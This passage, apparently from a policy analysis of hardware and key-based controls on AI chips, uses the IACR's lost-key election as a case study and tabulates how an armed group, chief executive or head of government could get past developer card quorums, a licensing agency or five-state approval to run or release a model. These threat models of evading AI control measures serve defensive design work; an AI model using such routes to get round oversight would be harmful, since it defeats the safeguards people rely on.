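The values are guesses, and setting the value of winning at 2, twice that of keeping the agreement, makes breaking it much more tempting. A bloc that secretly defeated the controls on its own chips might have a 74% chance of winning, because its rival's chips would still obey the rules and it could veto any attempt to loosen them. The analysis therefore finds that an agreement under which chips only report their use would probably be more stable. But such an agreement would not require anyone's signature before a chip runs, so it would not increase the number of people a usurper must recruit.

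### When a keyholder loses a key

In 2025 the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), the leading society of cryptographers, could not decrypt the result of its own election for three directors and four officers. It had used Helios, an online voting system that encrypts the ballots (IACR, 2025). The three members of the election committee each had a private key, and decrypting the result took all three keys, so that no two members could work out the result or read individual votes without the third.

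One trustee, Moti Yung, lost his key. In its announcement, reproduced in Gutmann's *When your security is too secure* (2025), the IACR called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and explained that nobody could now recover the result. heise online's *WTF* reports that the IACR immediately started a new election, in which two of the three keys would be enough, and promised a clear procedure for looking after them. Yung resigned as a trustee. According to NDTV, the second vote ran from 21 November to 20 December with the same candidates and electoral roll, and Michel Abdalla replaced Yung. Abdalla was the IACR's president, and his post was one of the seven up for election.

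The new rule made another lockout less likely and collusion easier. Suppose each trustee has a 5% chance of losing a key and, separately, a 5% chance of being dishonest.

| Rule | Chance that the result is lost | Chance that enough trustees are dishonest to decrypt it |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 14% | 1 in 8,000 |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | about 1 in 140 |

The association could hold its election again after another month's delay, whereas an issuer that lost every copy of a licence key could never restart its existing chips. The backups that Petrie recommends guard against this, but the people who can unlock them should not all work for one administrator.

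The approver scheme's process for changing rules has the same weakness as the IACR's original design. If one of the five states irretrievably lost its key, nobody could change the rules again, even to repair a security flaw or replace the missing key. Three of the other four could still extend the old rules. If each key has a 1% chance of being lost over the life of the chips, the chance of freezing the rules is about 5%, and the chance of losing three keys and stopping the chips is about one in 100,000. Letting four states replace the fifth's key would prevent the freeze, but it would also let them remove a fifth state just for obstructing them.

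### The count for three usurpers

The table at the end of this section compares an armed group, a chief executive and a head of government under three designs. Its results depend on the following assumptions.

- **Goal:** Under the card quorum, the usurper wants one approval to release the model. Under the other designs, they already have a copy and want to run it on 1,000 controlled chips after the current licences expire, or in a way that the current rules forbid.
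- **Card quorum:** The developer requires three of five cards, and one administrator can issue new ones.
- **Licensing body:** The agency issues weekly licences that owners can't save up. It also requires three of five cards and has one administrator who can replace them. The head of government appoints its director.
- **Five states:** All five must sign a rule change, and new rules last three months. In each state, one official can produce the signature. No state can coerce another, and every official understands what they are signing.
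- **Armed group:** It has enough members to hold one site and one official in its own country, but nobody inside the institutions and nobody abroad.
- **Chief executive:** They have no armed followers, and the developer's administrator knows what the new cards are for.
- **Head of government:** One loyal official knows the plan and directs it. The police believe their orders are lawful and will threaten an administrator with prison.
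- **Attacks on hardware:** Nobody can extract a key or defeat the chips' controls.
- **Revocation:** The time starts when someone who is willing and able to stop the usurper learns of the seizure. The developer can cancel cards within a day.

Under these assumptions, the five-state design does far better than the others. The armed group needs four willing officials abroad, because seizing them instead would mean hiring four captors for each official. The chief executive needs an official in each of the five states. The head of government needs four foreign officials as well as the loyal one at home.

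These higher numbers fall to zero if the current rules already allow what the usurper wants to do. They also assume that only one official in each state can sign. If one official in ten would help, the chance that four particular officials all agree is one in 10,000. If ten officials in each of the four states could sign alone, and the usurper could approach all of them, the chance of finding a willing one in every state would be about 18%. Requiring three officials in each state to sign, with no administrator able to replace them, would raise the number needed abroad from four to twelve.

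The licensing agency doesn't increase the number of willing people the armed group needs, because the group can force the administrator to issue cards. A chief executive can use the company's ordinary licences without outside help until the agency notices, and then needs one corrupt administrator there. Against a head of government, the agency offers no more protection than the developer's own quorum. Its main advantage is that stolen licences expire within a week, whereas a released model can't be recalled.

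The five-state scheme has the slowest revocation. Once a usurper installs forged or wrongly approved rules, the chips can follow them for three months, or indefinitely if the new rules remove the other approvers. Shorter-lived rules would reduce that time, but the five states would have to agree more often to keep their own chips running.

| Design | Usurper | Willing participants | People coerced | Objects taken | Time until revocation |
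|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's card quorum | Armed group | 0 | 1 administrator | 3 new cards | 1 day, but too late if the model has left |
| Developer's card quorum | Chief executive | 1; 0 if the administrator is deceived | 0 | 3 new cards | No limit unless an outsider can intervene |
| Developer's card quorum | Head of government | 1 | 1 administrator | 3 new cards | No limit unless a court intervenes |
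| National licensing body | Armed group | 0 | 1 administrator | 1,000 chips and 3 new cards | Up to 7 days after police retake the agency |
| National licensing body | Chief executive | 0 until the agency refuses a licence, then 1 | 0 | 3 new cards after a refusal | Up to 7 days after the agency regains control |
| National licensing body | Head of government | 1 | 1 administrator | 1,000 chips and 3 new cards | No limit unless a court intervenes, then up to 7 days |
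| Five states as approvers | Armed group | 4 | 1 official at home | 1,000 chips | Up to 3 months, or never if the new rules remove the other approvers |
| Five states as approvers | Chief executive | 5 | 0 | None | Up to 3 months, or never if the new rules remove the other approvers |
| Five states as approvers | Head of government | 5 | 0 | 1,000 chips | Up to 3 months, or never if the new rules remove the other approvers |
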